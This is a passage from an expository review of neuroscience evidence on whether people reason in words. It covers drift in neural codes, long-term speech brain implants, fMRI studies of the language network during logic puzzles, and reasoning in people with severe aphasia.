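Another possible cause of drift is that people look at a picture differently as it becomes familiar. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 adults who looked freely at photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. As the photographs became familiar, people concentrated on fewer parts of them, and the places they looked at differed more between sessions further apart. The researchers then darkened the parts of each photograph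 that a person had ignored in a given session and fed the results to an artificial neural network modelled on the visual areas of the primate brain. The network's responses to each photograph drifted even though its connections stayed the same.

Changes in gaze are therefore enough to produce drift, but the experiment included no brain recordings, so it is unclear how much of the drift in real brains they explain. The time between sessions also accounted for only about 0.1% of the variation in how much people's gaze differed. Marks and Goard had concluded that eye movements could not explain the drift in their mice, but Yuan and colleagues reply that mouse studies have often ignored gaze or reduced it to an average pupil position for each session. Reading could produce a similar effect, since someone who sees the same list of words for the sixth time probably skims it.

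### Readouts that survive drift

Suppose three neurons respond to "rose" with 4, 2 and 1 pulses in spring. The rest of the brain adds the pulses from the first two neurons, ignores the third, and treats a total of 6 as "rose" and 8 as "tulip". The table shows two possible responses to "rose" in autumn.

| | Response to "rose" | Correlation with spring | Total of first two neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
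| Spring | 4, 2, 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Autumn, if the sum survives | 3, 3, 5 | −0.76 | 6 |
| Autumn, if the sum changes | 5, 3, 1 | 0.98 | 8 |

In the second row, the pattern has almost reversed, but the readout still gives "rose" because the first neuron lost one pulse and the second gained one. In the third row, the pattern looks nearly the same as in spring, but the readout gives "tulip". The correlation between two sessions therefore doesn't show whether the rest of the brain has kept the word.

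Neuroscientists describe the second row as drift in a "null coding space", meaning changes that cancel out in the readout. Large populations of neurons allow many such changes. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* explains that many different combinations of activity can carry the same information, so single cells can change a great deal without disrupting the code.

In *Long-Term Variability in Visual Processing versus Perceptual Stability*, Paulsen, Masaracchia and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with MEG. They recorded one woman on eight days over about five months and used the data from seven of them. Each day she looked at the same 118 pictures, 27 of animals and the rest of inanimate things such as washing machines and strawberries. A 3D-printed cast held her head in the same position every time.

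The researchers could predict from the brain's response which day a recording came from, so something had changed over the months. They also trained a decoder on one day to tell animals from inanimate things and tested it on the others. It was right up to 61.8% of the time, compared with 63.0% on the day it was trained on (anything above 53.4% beat chance), and it did no worse on distant days than on near ones. There was also no decline in four other people, whom another team had recorded over 29 to 72 days.

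The result fits a readout that survives drift, but the evidence is weaker than the number of days suggests. The woman was scanned on four days in the first eight and on three more about five months later, so any two scans were either at most 16 days apart or at least 137 days apart. A lasting equipment difference between the two periods could have revealed the scanning day, although Paulsen and colleagues checked for this and found none. Telling animals from washing machines is also an easy test, and the responses to individual animals could have been swapped without affecting the score.

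If drift eventually reaches the dimensions that a readout relies on, the brain could adjust the readout. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* describes a program that does this using only regularities in the neural activity, without access to the right answers. It could still read a drifting population of neurons long after a fixed readout's accuracy would have fallen to chance. The program works best if most changes are small and a few are large. Otherwise it needs more neurons or slower drift. The paper presents the program as the best such a mechanism could do, and does not suggest that the brain uses it. If the brain does something similar, its representation of "rose" could keep the same computational role from one year to the next, even if both the neural pattern and the rule for reading it changed.

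### Words and speech implants

The human evidence that neural responses drift, and that some readouts keep working despite the drift, comes from studies using pictures. Responses in the areas that respond to words might drift faster, more slowly or not at all. There seems to be no study that had people read or hear the same words over months and tested whether their brain responses grew less alike.

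The closest evidence comes from speech implants, which let people with paralysis communicate by trying to speak. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat, and a program turns the recorded activity into words. If the program keeps working for months without retraining, the activity must still contain the patterns the program learned to use.

In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (Luo, Angrick and colleagues, 2023), a man whose speech was severely impaired by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used six spoken commands ("up", "down", "left", "right", "enter" and "back") to operate a communication board, and later lights and a television. The researchers collected the last training data for the decoding program 120 days after the implant operation and never retrained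 it. From day 194 to day 285, its median accuracy on the communication board was 90.6%, compared with about 16% by chance, and showed no downward trend.

Luo and colleagues also ran something close to a time-gap test, correlating the activity for each command with the average activity for the same command in the training data. The correlation rose slightly over the three months, whereas drift would have lowered it. But each electrode sat on the surface of the brain and pooled the activity of many neurons, so individual cells could have drifted unnoticed. Six commands are also much easier to tell apart than the thousands of words in a person's vocabulary.

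Ouyang, Walmsley and colleagues (2026), in *Stable speech BCI performance during slow progression of ALS*, followed the same man's implant for 25 months while he repeated 12 syllables, such as "bah" and "zoo". A decoder trained on the first six months averaged 55.7% on later recordings (chance was 8.3%), but its accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points over the following year and a half. A decoder trained on months 7 to 11 averaged 65.9% on months 12 to 25, with no significant decline, even though his disease was slowly changing how he pronounced vowels. The first decoder's decline probably had more to do with the implant than with the man's code for syllables, because the signals strengthened for the first six months after surgery and then levelled off.

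Another man with ALS has used an implant for more than 3,800 hours, with a much larger vocabulary. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that he communicated more than 183,000 sentences at home in nearly two years. His electrodes penetrate the cortex and pick up the pulses of nearby cells. The program worked out which speech sounds he was attempting and chose from 125,000 words, but it kept retraining itself in the background to correct for slow shifts in neural activity. Its success therefore doesn't show that a program that was never retrained would have kept working, and the need for retraining suggests some drift.

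Card and colleagues also mapped how much the activity at each electrode changed when the man went from resting to speaking. On three of the four electrode arrays, maps made more than 18 months apart had a similarity above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same relative pattern. Because these maps combine all the words he said, they show that the same patches of cortex kept taking part in speech, but not whether a single word, such as "rose", kept its own pattern.

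All these implants detect attempts to move the mouth. In Luo's study, the most influential electrodes lay over an area associated with lip movement, so the stable signal for "up" was presumably a stable plan for saying it. Such a plan is still a code for a word form, which the picture studies cannot show, but a person could have a lasting plan for pronouncing a word without using that word to think.

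The gap is smaller if silent speech uses the same code. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* reports that inner speech, silent reading and listening also produce activity in the speech motor cortex that differs between seven words. In *Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus*, Wandelt, Bjånes and colleagues (2024) recorded from an area of the parietal lobe while two people with paralysed limbs said eight words silently. A real-time decoder identified the word 79% of the time for one person and 23% for the other, against 12.5% by chance. In the first person, a decoder trained on silent speech also worked on speech aloud and on written words. Two of the eight "words" were meaningless ("nifzig" and "bindip"), and the decoder recognised them about as well as the real ones, which suggests that it relied on sound. But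 Wandelt and colleagues trained a new decoder each day, so their results cannot show whether the code for a silent word lasts until the next week.

Concept cells give evidence about how long responses to written words last, but only over a day. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) recorded from 17 epilepsy patients through the night and found 86 neurons that responded to one picture and its written name. The example neurons they show still responded to both the next morning, almost 24 hours after the researchers first identified them. Because these neurons respond to the picture as well as the name, even a code that lasted for years would be a code for the concept rather than the word.

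On a larger scale, language processing seems to change little over a few months. *Tracking longitudinal language network reorganisation using functional MRI connectivity fingerprints* reports on 17 healthy people who generated words and judged which meanings go together in two scans about four months apart. The researchers measured how closely activity in two frontal language areas rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain, and found no difference between the scans. This result doesn't show whether responses to single words within those areas also stay the same.

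The data for a proper test may already exist. Mantegna and colleagues recorded 80 hours of MEG from one listener over many sessions, and those recordings must contain thousands of occurrences of common words. Researchers could check whether the responses to "the" or "said" become less similar as more days separate them, provided they compare occurrences in similar sentences.

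## Whether the language areas respond when people reason

Researchers can test whether people reason in words without finding a neural code for any word. If a gardener works out which rose needs water by silently putting English sentences together, the brain areas that handle English words and grammar should be more active than when she solves a problem that needs no words. This holds even if her brain's response to "rose" has drifted since last year or changes from sentence to sentence, because the test measures only the overall level of activity in an area. The test therefore cannot show whether words have repeatable codes.

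Much of the evidence comes from Fedorenko's laboratory at MIT. Her team first finds each person's language areas with a short scan called a localizer, then uses separate data to measure how those areas respond. To study reasoning, they compare the areas' responses to harder and easier versions of a task. The two versions look similar and require similar button presses, so a difference in response should mostly reflect the extra reasoning.

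### Finding each person's language areas

The language network lies on the outer side of the frontal and temporal lobes. *The language network as a natural kind* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reports that the network responds even when people produce single words, for example by naming a picture. It would therefore presumably respond if people reasoned by silently producing strings of words without grammar.

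In the most common localizer, volunteers read sentences such as "nobody could have predicted the earthquake" and strings of nonwords such as "u bizby acworrily mape las pome". Reading either involves looking at letters and perhaps sounding them out, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so voxels that respond more to the sentences probably process one or both. The scan takes about 12 minutes. Much the same areas respond more to clear speech than to distorted speech, so the result doesn't depend much on the details of the task.

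To measure the response of a person's language areas, Lipkin, Tuckute and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic atlas for the language network based on precision fMRI data*, start with large outlines that mark where these areas usually lie. Within each outline, they choose the 10% of the person's voxels with the strongest response to language compared with the control condition. They choose the voxels with one run of the localizer and measure the response in the other, then swap the runs and average the results, so that voxels that qualified by chance don't inflate the result.

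Researchers map each person's language areas separately because their position varies. In each of 806 people, Lipkin and colleagues marked the 10% of voxels across the whole brain that responded most strongly to language, then overlaid the maps. At the location with the most overlap, only 82% of people had a marked voxel. Aligning the brains by their surface folds raised the highest overlap to 90%.

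The language areas also lie close to areas with very different functions, including the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas in both hemispheres that become more active during many kinds of difficult task. Suppose a location belongs to the language network in six people out of ten and to the multiple demand network in four. A hard puzzle raises the signal by 2% in the multiple demand network and doesn't change it in the language network. The average rise at that location across the ten people is 0.8%. Because the location also responds to sentences on average, a researcher might conclude that a language area helps to solve puzzles, even though nobody's language areas responded to the puzzle.

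Some of the evidence that logic uses language areas may come from activity in neighboring areas. *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* describes an experiment in which Goel and Dolan found more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus during deduction than during induction. A meta-analysis by Prado and colleagues also placed this region in a core system for reasoning. But the region contains other areas besides part of the language network, and a meta-analysis of average locations cannot show which of them was active in any one person.

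To test whether the language network exists only because researchers define it with a localizer, Cory Shain and Fedorenko analysed 1,957 scanning sessions from 1,199 people, according to Stanford's *Brain scans reveal language-specific brain networks* (2026). They grouped brain areas whose activity rose and fell together, regardless of what the person was doing. In each person they found a group that resembled the language network and responded strongly to language and to little else. They found a very similar group when they used only scans from nonlinguistic tasks.

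In Nature Communications' *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer asked whether Shain and Fedorenko's maps were good enough, since they correlated with people's responses to language at only about 0.35. Shain and Fedorenko replied that scans are noisy, and that two published maps of the language network correlate with each other at only 0.37. The maps based on nonlinguistic tasks matched the localizer less well than the maps based on all the data, perhaps just because they used less data. The network's existence seems well established, but its exact borders in a given person are uncertain.

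The language network may also have more parts than researchers usually measure. In *The extended language network*, Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2025) examined 772 people and found 17 areas outside the usual frontal and temporal ones that respond to both written and spoken language. They include areas in the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the middle of the frontal lobes. Most of the 17 respond more to language than to a hard spatial memory task, the only nonlinguistic task used for comparison. The extended network takes up only about 3.5% of the brain's grey matter. Studies of reasoning usually measure five core areas in the left hemisphere, so they could miss reasoning that relied on one of the others.

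### Logic compared with grammar

In an important forerunner of the current work, *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) scanned 15 students as they judged whether one sentence followed from another. Some inferences depended on logical words, as in the step from "If both X and Z then not Y" to "If Y then either not X or not Z". Others depended on who did what to whom, as in the step from "It was X that Y saw Z take" to "Z was seen by Y taking X". The students also judged whether the same sentences were grammatical. Subtracting the brain's response to the grammar task from its response to the inference task removes most of the activity that comes from reading.

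After this subtraction, the inferences about who did what activated classic language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. The logical inferences did not activate these areas, but they did activate one area near the front of the left frontal lobe and another in its upper middle part. Both kinds of inference activated frontal and parietal areas that respond to many demanding tasks.

Monti and colleagues suggest two reasons why earlier experiments on deduction disagreed. Some used very simple arguments and repeated them so often that volunteers could answer by matching patterns. Others measured activity only from the moment the conclusion appeared, by which time people may already have done much of the reasoning. In an earlier scanning study, *Functional neuroanatomy of deductive inference*, Monti, Osherson and colleagues varied how hard the arguments were while keeping their language equally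 complex. Fedorenko's laboratory later used a similar comparison.

The 2009 experiment has two weaknesses. Judging grammar uses the language areas, so subtracting that activity would also hide any language activity that the logical task needed to the same degree. Monti and colleagues also averaged the 15 brains and chose regions by anatomy, without a localizer. Both kinds of inference activated part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, with peaks about 2 centimetres apart, but an average cannot show whether the two responses overlapped in any single person.

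The inferences about who did what are a problem for the claim that language areas never take part in thinking. Monti and colleagues conclude that a person's knowledge of language is enough to draw them. A defender of the claim can reply that the students were really comparing the grammar of two sentences, which everyone would expect to require language. The inferences are an exception to the claim only if working out that two sentences describe the same event counts as reasoning, rather than just understanding.

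### Number rules, syllogisms and pattern matrices

In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) used the localizer method to study logical reasoning. They scanned 29 adults. Of these, 17 did a number task and a pattern task, and 23 judged syllogisms.

In the number task, volunteers saw one list of digits turned into another and had to work out the rule. If 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1 and 8 6 becomes 6 8, then 5 9 2 should become 2 9 5. Other rules added 2 to every number or removed repeated numbers. After eight problems with the same rule, the researchers revealed the rule in a diagram, and the volunteers applied it to two more lists. Kean and colleagues compared finding a rule (induction) with applying a known one.

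In the syllogism task, volunteers judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. The easy problems used a pattern called modus ponens, as in "If the rose is red, it has thorns. The rose is red. So it has thorns." The hard ones used modus tollens, as in "If the rose is red, it has thorns. The rose has no thorns. So it is not red." The two patterns use almost the same words and grammar, but people find modus tollens harder. In half the problems, nonwords replaced the main words, as in "If the tep is ag".

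In the pattern task, volunteers saw four geometric pictures and chose the one that did not fit. In the easy version, three pictures might show the same simple shape and the fourth a different one, so they could spot the answer by eye. In the hard version, they had to find a rule that the other three followed. Psychologists call such puzzles matrices and often use them in intelligence tests.

The table shows the language network's average response as a percentage change from its level while people looked at a cross on the screen. The differences were calculated from unrounded figures.

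| Comparison | Control or easier condition | Main or harder condition | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences and nonwords (localizer) | 0.74 | 2.29 | 1.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Finding and applying a number rule | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Hard and easy syllogisms | 1.94 | 1.89 | −0.04 | 0.71 |
| Hard and easy matrices | −0.22 | −0.07 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

The network did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones, although volunteers were slower and less accurate on the hard ones. The number task produced a reliable difference, but it was only about a sixth as large as the difference between sentences and nonwords. Finding a rule also raised activity less than reading nonwords did (0.40 compared with 0.74). The volunteers may have silently named the digits or put a possible rule into words, such as "swap the ends", but the scans cannot show whether this helped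 them.

A difference that is not statistically significant could still be real. The p-values imply that the true difference probably lies between about −0.28 and 0.19 for syllogisms, and between about −0.04 and 0.35 for matrices. The data therefore rule out a response to harder logic anywhere near as large as the response to sentences, but not a small one like the response to number rules.

Kean and colleagues also compared syllogisms that used real words with syllogisms that used nonwords. The language network normally responds less to nonsense with English grammar, such as "The flumpy blork was clooding in the meaves", than to real sentences. In the syllogism task, however, it responded no more to real words than to nonwords. Kean and colleagues speculate that volunteers ignored what the words meant and treated both "block" and "tep" as variables. The language areas would then work out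 only the structure of each sentence and pass it to another system, which would do the reasoning.

### Where the reasoning did register

If the scans had shown no response to harder logic anywhere in the brain, the volunteers might not have been trying, or the scanner might not have been sensitive enough. Kean and colleagues therefore looked for a response outside the language areas, beginning with the multiple demand network. People with damage to this network tend to lose some of their ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Its localizer compares a hard memory task with an easier one. Squares light up in a three-by-four grid, and volunteers have to remember eight locations in the hard condition and four in the easy one.

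The multiple demand network responded strongly when volunteers worked out number rules and when they solved hard matrices (p below 0.001 for both). It did not respond more to hard syllogisms than to easy ones (p above 0.48). A whole-brain search found several other frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to the hard syllogisms, and the researchers confirmed this in data they had not used for the search. The scanner could therefore detect the volunteers' reasoning outside the language network.

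The split between induction and deduction also suggests that the brain has no single system for reasoning. If so, researchers have to test each kind of reasoning separately, because the language areas may be inactive in one kind and active in another.

### Other kinds of thinking

According to the review by Fedorenko and colleagues, the language areas respond little or not at all when people do arithmetic. In one such task, described in Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary*, volunteers add three numbers to a running total. The numbers are between 2 and 4 in the easy condition and between 6 and 8 in the hard one. The subtitle of *Thought Beyond Language* by Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2012) refers to a "neural dissociation" between algebra and natural language.

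The language areas respond little when people work out what a computer program does, even though code has symbols and a grammar, and many of its commands are English words. The multiple demand network responds strongly to the same task.

Thinking about other people's minds is harder to test. In a common task, volunteers read short stories, some about a person with a false belief and some about an outdated photograph. Researchers later found that the stories about beliefs use more complex language, so a stronger response to them in the language areas may have nothing to do with understanding minds. The silent cartoon *Partly Cloudy* avoids this problem. Researchers compare brain responses to moments that show what the characters think or feel with responses to moments that show physical events. According to the review, the language areas respond little when people reason about what others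 think.

*Separating logic and language*, an MIT news article by Michalowski, lists object categorization among the kinds of thinking that Fedorenko's laboratory has found not to rely on language, even though words such as "tulip" and "rose" are names for categories.

The evidence is less clear for reasoning about the meaning of things in pictures. The review cites studies that found no response in the language areas, but it also reports some response, at most half as strong as the response to language, when people judged the meaning of pictures. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that this response may be a by-product, because patients with severe aphasia do well on the same task. It could arise if, for instance, people who see a picture of a rose automatically think of the word.

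Some of language comprehension also seems to happen outside the language network. The network responds as strongly to a list of unrelated sentences as to a connected passage, although a reader of the passage also has to work out how each sentence relates to the last. That part of comprehension probably takes place in other areas.

### Sentences as carriers of the premises

In the syllogism task, the language network responded strongly to both easy and hard problems, at nearly the level it reached for sentences in the localizer. Subtracting one response from the other shows whether the network is sensitive to logical difficulty, but not whether people hold the premises as English sentences while they reason. Suppose a volunteer holds the sentence "If the rose is red, it has thorns" in the language network while another area works out what follows from it. Easy and hard problems require holding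 almost the same sentences, so the difference between the responses would be close to zero, as it was, even though English was part of the reasoning.

Kean and colleagues reply that the language areas have to process any problem written in sentences before a different system can solve it. Similarly, Monti and Osherson argue in *Logic, language and the brain* that language matters only at an initial stage, when the brain converts the premises into a nonverbal form. This is plausible, but the syllogism scans do not test it, because they do not show when the language areas stop contributing or what form the premises take afterwards.

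The syllogism result is evidence against the idea that people work through hard problems in silent sentences, which is probably close to what most people mean when they say that they think in words. Someone could solve the hard problem this way: suppose the rose were red; then it would have thorns; but it has none; so it can't be red. The easy problem doesn't need these extra steps. If the volunteers had put them into English, the language network should have responded more to the hard problems, but it didn't.

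The matrices avoid the problem of carriers because they contain no sentences. The language network stayed slightly below its resting level even for the hard patterns. But the resting level is measured while people look at a cross on a screen, and they may well be thinking in words then. Hurlburt's volunteers reported inner speech at many random moments of the day. A response near the resting level could therefore still include some language.

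### Words that a scan could miss

The language areas might also contribute too briefly for fMRI to detect. Suppose a person uses words for half a second while solving a ten-second problem. If responses simply add up over time, the average response over the problem would be a twentieth of the sentence effect, or about 0.08%. That is too small to distinguish reliably from zero in either the syllogism data or the matrix data. Kean and colleagues accept this point and say that recordings from electrodes inside the skull might reveal such brief activity.

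Average activity can also stay the same while the pattern across voxels changes. Suppose four voxels respond with 3, 1, 2 and 2 to one step of an argument, and with 1, 3, 2 and 2 to another. The average is 2 for both, but a decoder could distinguish the two steps. Kean and colleagues compared average responses, both for the whole network and for each of its five areas, so their analysis would miss this difference. A decoder would be most informative with the matrices. If it could identify the rule a person had in mind from activity in the language areas, that would be hard to explain without some verbal reasoning or commentary. With syllogisms, it might only pick up differences between the sentences on the screen.

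The localizer also deliberately excludes the areas that plan the movements of speech, which respond to nonwords as well as to real words. But the implant studies found signs of silent speech in the motor cortex and the supramarginal gyrus, which lie outside the core language network. A person who reasoned by silently sounding out words might therefore use areas that the reasoning studies did not measure. Kean and colleagues point out that most theories about language in thought concern the meanings of words or their grammar, which the language network does handle. This is a good reply to Carruthers, who relies on syntax, but a weaker one to someone who thinks that the sound of inner speech contributes to reasoning, for example by helping a person remember a premise.

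### Helping without being the medium

Kean and colleagues suggest that words may help people reason by storing intermediate results, much as written digits or diagrams do. In their view, the reasoning itself takes another form. Scans would have trouble telling this apart from thinking in words, because saying a result such as "not red" to oneself would activate the language areas in both cases. So when the language areas do respond, we need other evidence to show that language is only a helper.

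They also suggest that the brain might keep logic separate from language because natural language is often ambiguous. "Every gardener planted a rose", for instance, could describe one shared rose or many different ones, and a system for logic has to treat these as separate claims. This makes English a poor format for formal proofs, but everyday reasoning is often vague, and ambiguity might do it little harm.

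All three tasks are formal puzzles, and Kean and colleagues say future work should include reasoning in realistic contexts and purely deductive problems without words. An inactive language network during these puzzles does not refute Carruthers's proposal, because number lists and geometric patterns don't obviously require people to combine thoughts from different domains, such as the shape of a room and the colour of a wall. Scanning people during a task like the one Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues used would be more relevant to his proposal.

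Even a clear response in a language area would not show that people need that area to reason. The small response to number rules could come from words that made no difference to the answers, or from words that a few volunteers needed. To find out, researchers have to disrupt the language areas or study people who have lost the use of them. Kean and colleagues cite *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* as evidence from magnetic brain stimulation that agrees with their scans. They also gave a paper version of the number task to two men with severe aphasia, who solved most of the rules.

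## What people with severe aphasia can still reason about

Brain damage, unlike brain scans, can show whether people need their language areas to reason. If a stroke destroys most of a man's language areas and he still reasons normally, his reasoning does not depend on them. Aphasia is the loss of language through brain damage, and researchers have tested the reasoning of a few people with very severe aphasia at length.

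If a patient loses language but can still reason, reasoning can work without language. Losing both is harder to interpret, because one stroke can take away language and reasoning even if neither depends on the other. Many strokes that cause severe aphasia affect the left middle cerebral artery, which supplies blood to large parts of the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes.

When a patient loses one ability but keeps another, neuropsychologists call the pattern a dissociation. It can mislead if the preserved task is easier, since brain damage may impair only the harder tasks. But difficulty alone can't explain the pattern if other patients show the reverse, and Fedorenko and colleagues point to people whose brain damage has made it hard for them to reason and solve problems but has left their language intact.

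### Number rules and matrices

Kean and colleagues tested two men, S.A. and G.S., on paper versions of the number task and the matrices that the team had used in the scanner. S.A., aged 78, had lost most of his language at 45, when an infection inside the skull damaged a major artery. G.S., aged 50, had had a stroke at 48. Both had large areas of damage in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Neither could reliably understand a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin", where only the grammar shows who splashed whom, and both scored at or near chance on several tests of this kind.

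S.A. nevertheless worked out 19 of 25 number rules, and G.S. worked out 39 of 40. The men wrote the list of digits that should come next and never had to put a rule into words. The researchers moved on to the next rule once a man had answered four problems in a row correctly. G.S. also drew diagrams of some rules, such as reversing the list. Forty people of similar age, who each tried ten of the rules, did about as well as the two men.

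In the matrix test, the men chose which of five pictures completed a pattern. S.A. solved 25 of the 30 problems, more than roughly 99% of people his age, and G.S. solved 26, more than roughly 96% of people his age.

Kean and colleagues did not give the men syllogisms, because syllogisms consist of sentences. In the scans, hard syllogisms engaged different areas from number rules and matrices, so the men's success does not show that the kind of deduction used in syllogisms also survives without language.

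### One patient and a few controls

To compare each man with the controls on the number task, the researchers used a test that the psychologists Crawford and Howell brought into the field in 1998:

t = (x − M) / (s √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, n is the number of controls, M is their average score and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely their scores spread. The square root allows for the uncertainty in an average taken from a small group. The researcher then compares t with a cutoff from a table, which is more extreme when n is small. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that treating the figures from a small group as exact would label too many healthy people as impaired.

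Suppose ten controls solve 8 of 10 rules on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and a patient solves 6. Then t = (6 − 8) / (1.5 × √1.1) = −1.27. With ten controls, a test for a deficit at the usual 5% level requires a t below −1.83. The patient therefore counts as normal, although he solved a quarter fewer rules than the average control. Only a score of 5 or lower would count as a deficit.

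Crawford and Howell's test can easily miss a real impairment. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate that if brain damage has lowered a patient's expected score by two standard deviations (from 8 to 5 in the example), the test detects the deficit only 58% of the time with 16 controls. Even an unlimited number of controls would raise this only to about 64%, because the patient's own score would still vary as much. *Maximising the power of comparing single cases* (2007) reports that testing the patient again improves detection.

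A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unimpaired. The evidence for S.A. and G.S. is stronger. Their p-values on the number task were above 0.499, which places each man within about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the control average. Both scored well above average on the matrices, so low statistical power is not a concern there. But nobody knows how they would have scored before their injuries, and they may have declined from a higher level.

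A dissociation also requires a real gap between the two abilities. By the usual criteria, a patient shows one if he is impaired on one task and within the normal range on another, so someone who barely fails the first and barely passes the second would qualify even though his two results hardly differ. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, simulated such comparisons and found that the usual criteria often detect dissociations in healthy people. They propose also requiring the gap between the patient's scores to be unusual compared with the gaps among controls. S.A. and G.S. would presumably meet this stricter standard, since they scored near chance on simple sentences and near the top of their age group on matrices.

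### Arithmetic without grammar

Some researchers have suggested that arithmetic borrows its structure from grammar. "The man killed the lion" and "The lion killed the man" contain the same words in different roles, much as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, tested this idea with three men with severe aphasia, S.A. (aged 57), P.R. (59) and S.O. (56). S.O. was a former university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics. The table shows some of their scores.

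| Task | Chance score | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (out of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Judging whether written sentences are grammatical (out of 40) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
| Matching spoken words to pictures (out of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Subtractions such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 (out of 40) | none | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Divisions such as 60 ÷ 12 and 12 ÷ 60 (out of 40) | none | 37 | 34 | 38 |
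| Calculations with brackets (out of 64) | none | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The calculations with brackets test whether a person notices structure. Someone who works through 36 ÷ (3 × 2) from left to right gets 24, but the correct answer is 6. The men made this kind of mistake on only one to four of the 64 problems, so most of their errors had other causes. They could also apply a rule repeatedly. When asked to write ever larger numbers below a limit, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99 and 2.995, then 2.997 and 2.999, and then went back to adding decimal places.

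The men did not seem to calculate in number words either. S.O. counted out the right number of counters 67% of the time when he read a number word, and every time when he read digits. He wrote the correct word for a quantity only 14% of the time. Varley and colleagues reason that anyone who calculated in such an unreliable code would get most sums wrong.

The study reports no control group for the arithmetic, and the men's accuracy may have fallen. S.O. got only 13 of 20 ordinary multiplications and 11 of 20 divisions right, presumably worse than he would have done as a professor.

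Varley and colleagues see two possible explanations for the men's success. Language and arithmetic may have separate systems for handling structure, or they may share one that the men could still use for arithmetic but not for language. The second explanation would fit Chomsky and Watumull's view that the capacity to build structures is broader than English. Even then, the men calculated without assembling English sentences.

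The scores also bear on Watumull's distinction between knowing a language and using it. S.O. judged 35 of 40 sentences correctly, so he probably kept much of his knowledge of grammar even though he could not use it to understand who did what. S.A. and P.R. did not score reliably above chance, so it is much harder to argue that they kept much of theirs.

### Other people's beliefs and pictured events

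In 2000, Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a patient with severely impaired grammar passed a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs, after training on what the task required. Ian Apperly and colleagues later described another patient who could also handle beliefs about beliefs, as in "Ann thinks that Ben thinks the shears are in the shed". English often describes beliefs this way, with one sentence inside another, but these cases suggest that people can reason about beliefs without being able to build such sentences.

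Carruthers's proposal that adults need sentences to combine different kinds of information faces a similar challenge. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, argue that language supports reasoning, but they acknowledge a study in which five people with aphasia attempted a task that combines spatial layout with a landmark. Earlier researchers had used this task to argue that such combinations rely on language. The researchers who ran the study concluded that people can do it without language, although language probably helps. This counts against Carruthers's proposal only to the extent that the five had lost the syntax he thinks necessary.

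*The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics* (Ivanova, Mineroff and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example of language areas that are active during a task but not needed for it. The study used pairs of pictures in which two characters swap roles. In one picture a police officer arrests a criminal, and in the other the criminal arrests the officer. Both pictures show the same characters, so a person has to work out who is doing what to whom to judge which is plausible.

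In 21 healthy adults, the language areas responded more when people judged whether the pictures were plausible than when they judged which way the pictures were moving. Sentences about the same events produced an even stronger response. The researchers then tested S.A. and P.R., who were now 68 and 70. Both had great difficulty matching sentences to these pictures, but they did nearly as well as healthy people their age when judging whether the events were plausible.

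The patients show that people can judge the pictures without describing them to themselves in words. Fedorenko and colleagues suggest that the language areas may respond without contributing to the judgement. *The Language Network Reliably "Tracks" Naturalistic Meaningful Nonverbal Stimuli* reports that these areas also follow meaningful nonverbal material when people just watch it and have no task that words would help with.

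In the earlier scans by Monti and colleagues, inferences about who did what to whom activated the language areas, but the volunteers were comparing sentences. The aphasia findings suggest that people can identify the same roles in pictures without language, so the activation may have come from processing the sentences.

### Disrupting a language area for a short time

Magnetic pulses to the scalp can briefly reduce activity in the brain area below. Unlike a stroke, this gives the brain no time to find another way of doing a task. In the experiment that Kean and colleagues cite, researchers disrupted either Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe that earlier work had linked to grammar, or, for comparison, an area in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes that earlier work had linked to logic. Volunteers did one task that required grammar and another that required deduction.

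Disrupting Broca's area made people worse at the language task but did not affect their deduction. Disrupting the other area did the reverse, though to a lesser degree. This is more convincing than finding only that reasoning was unaffected, because the pulses over Broca's area clearly impaired language, and the pulses over the other area made people worse at deduction, so that task could be disrupted. The experiment also covers deduction, which the tests of S.A. and G.S. did not isolate.

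But Broca's area is only one part of the language network. Fedorenko and colleagues note that damage to small areas of the network does not cause severe or lasting language problems, because the other areas can do much the same work. The rest of the network might likewise have kept supporting deduction while the pulses disturbed Broca's area.

### When reasoning declines with language

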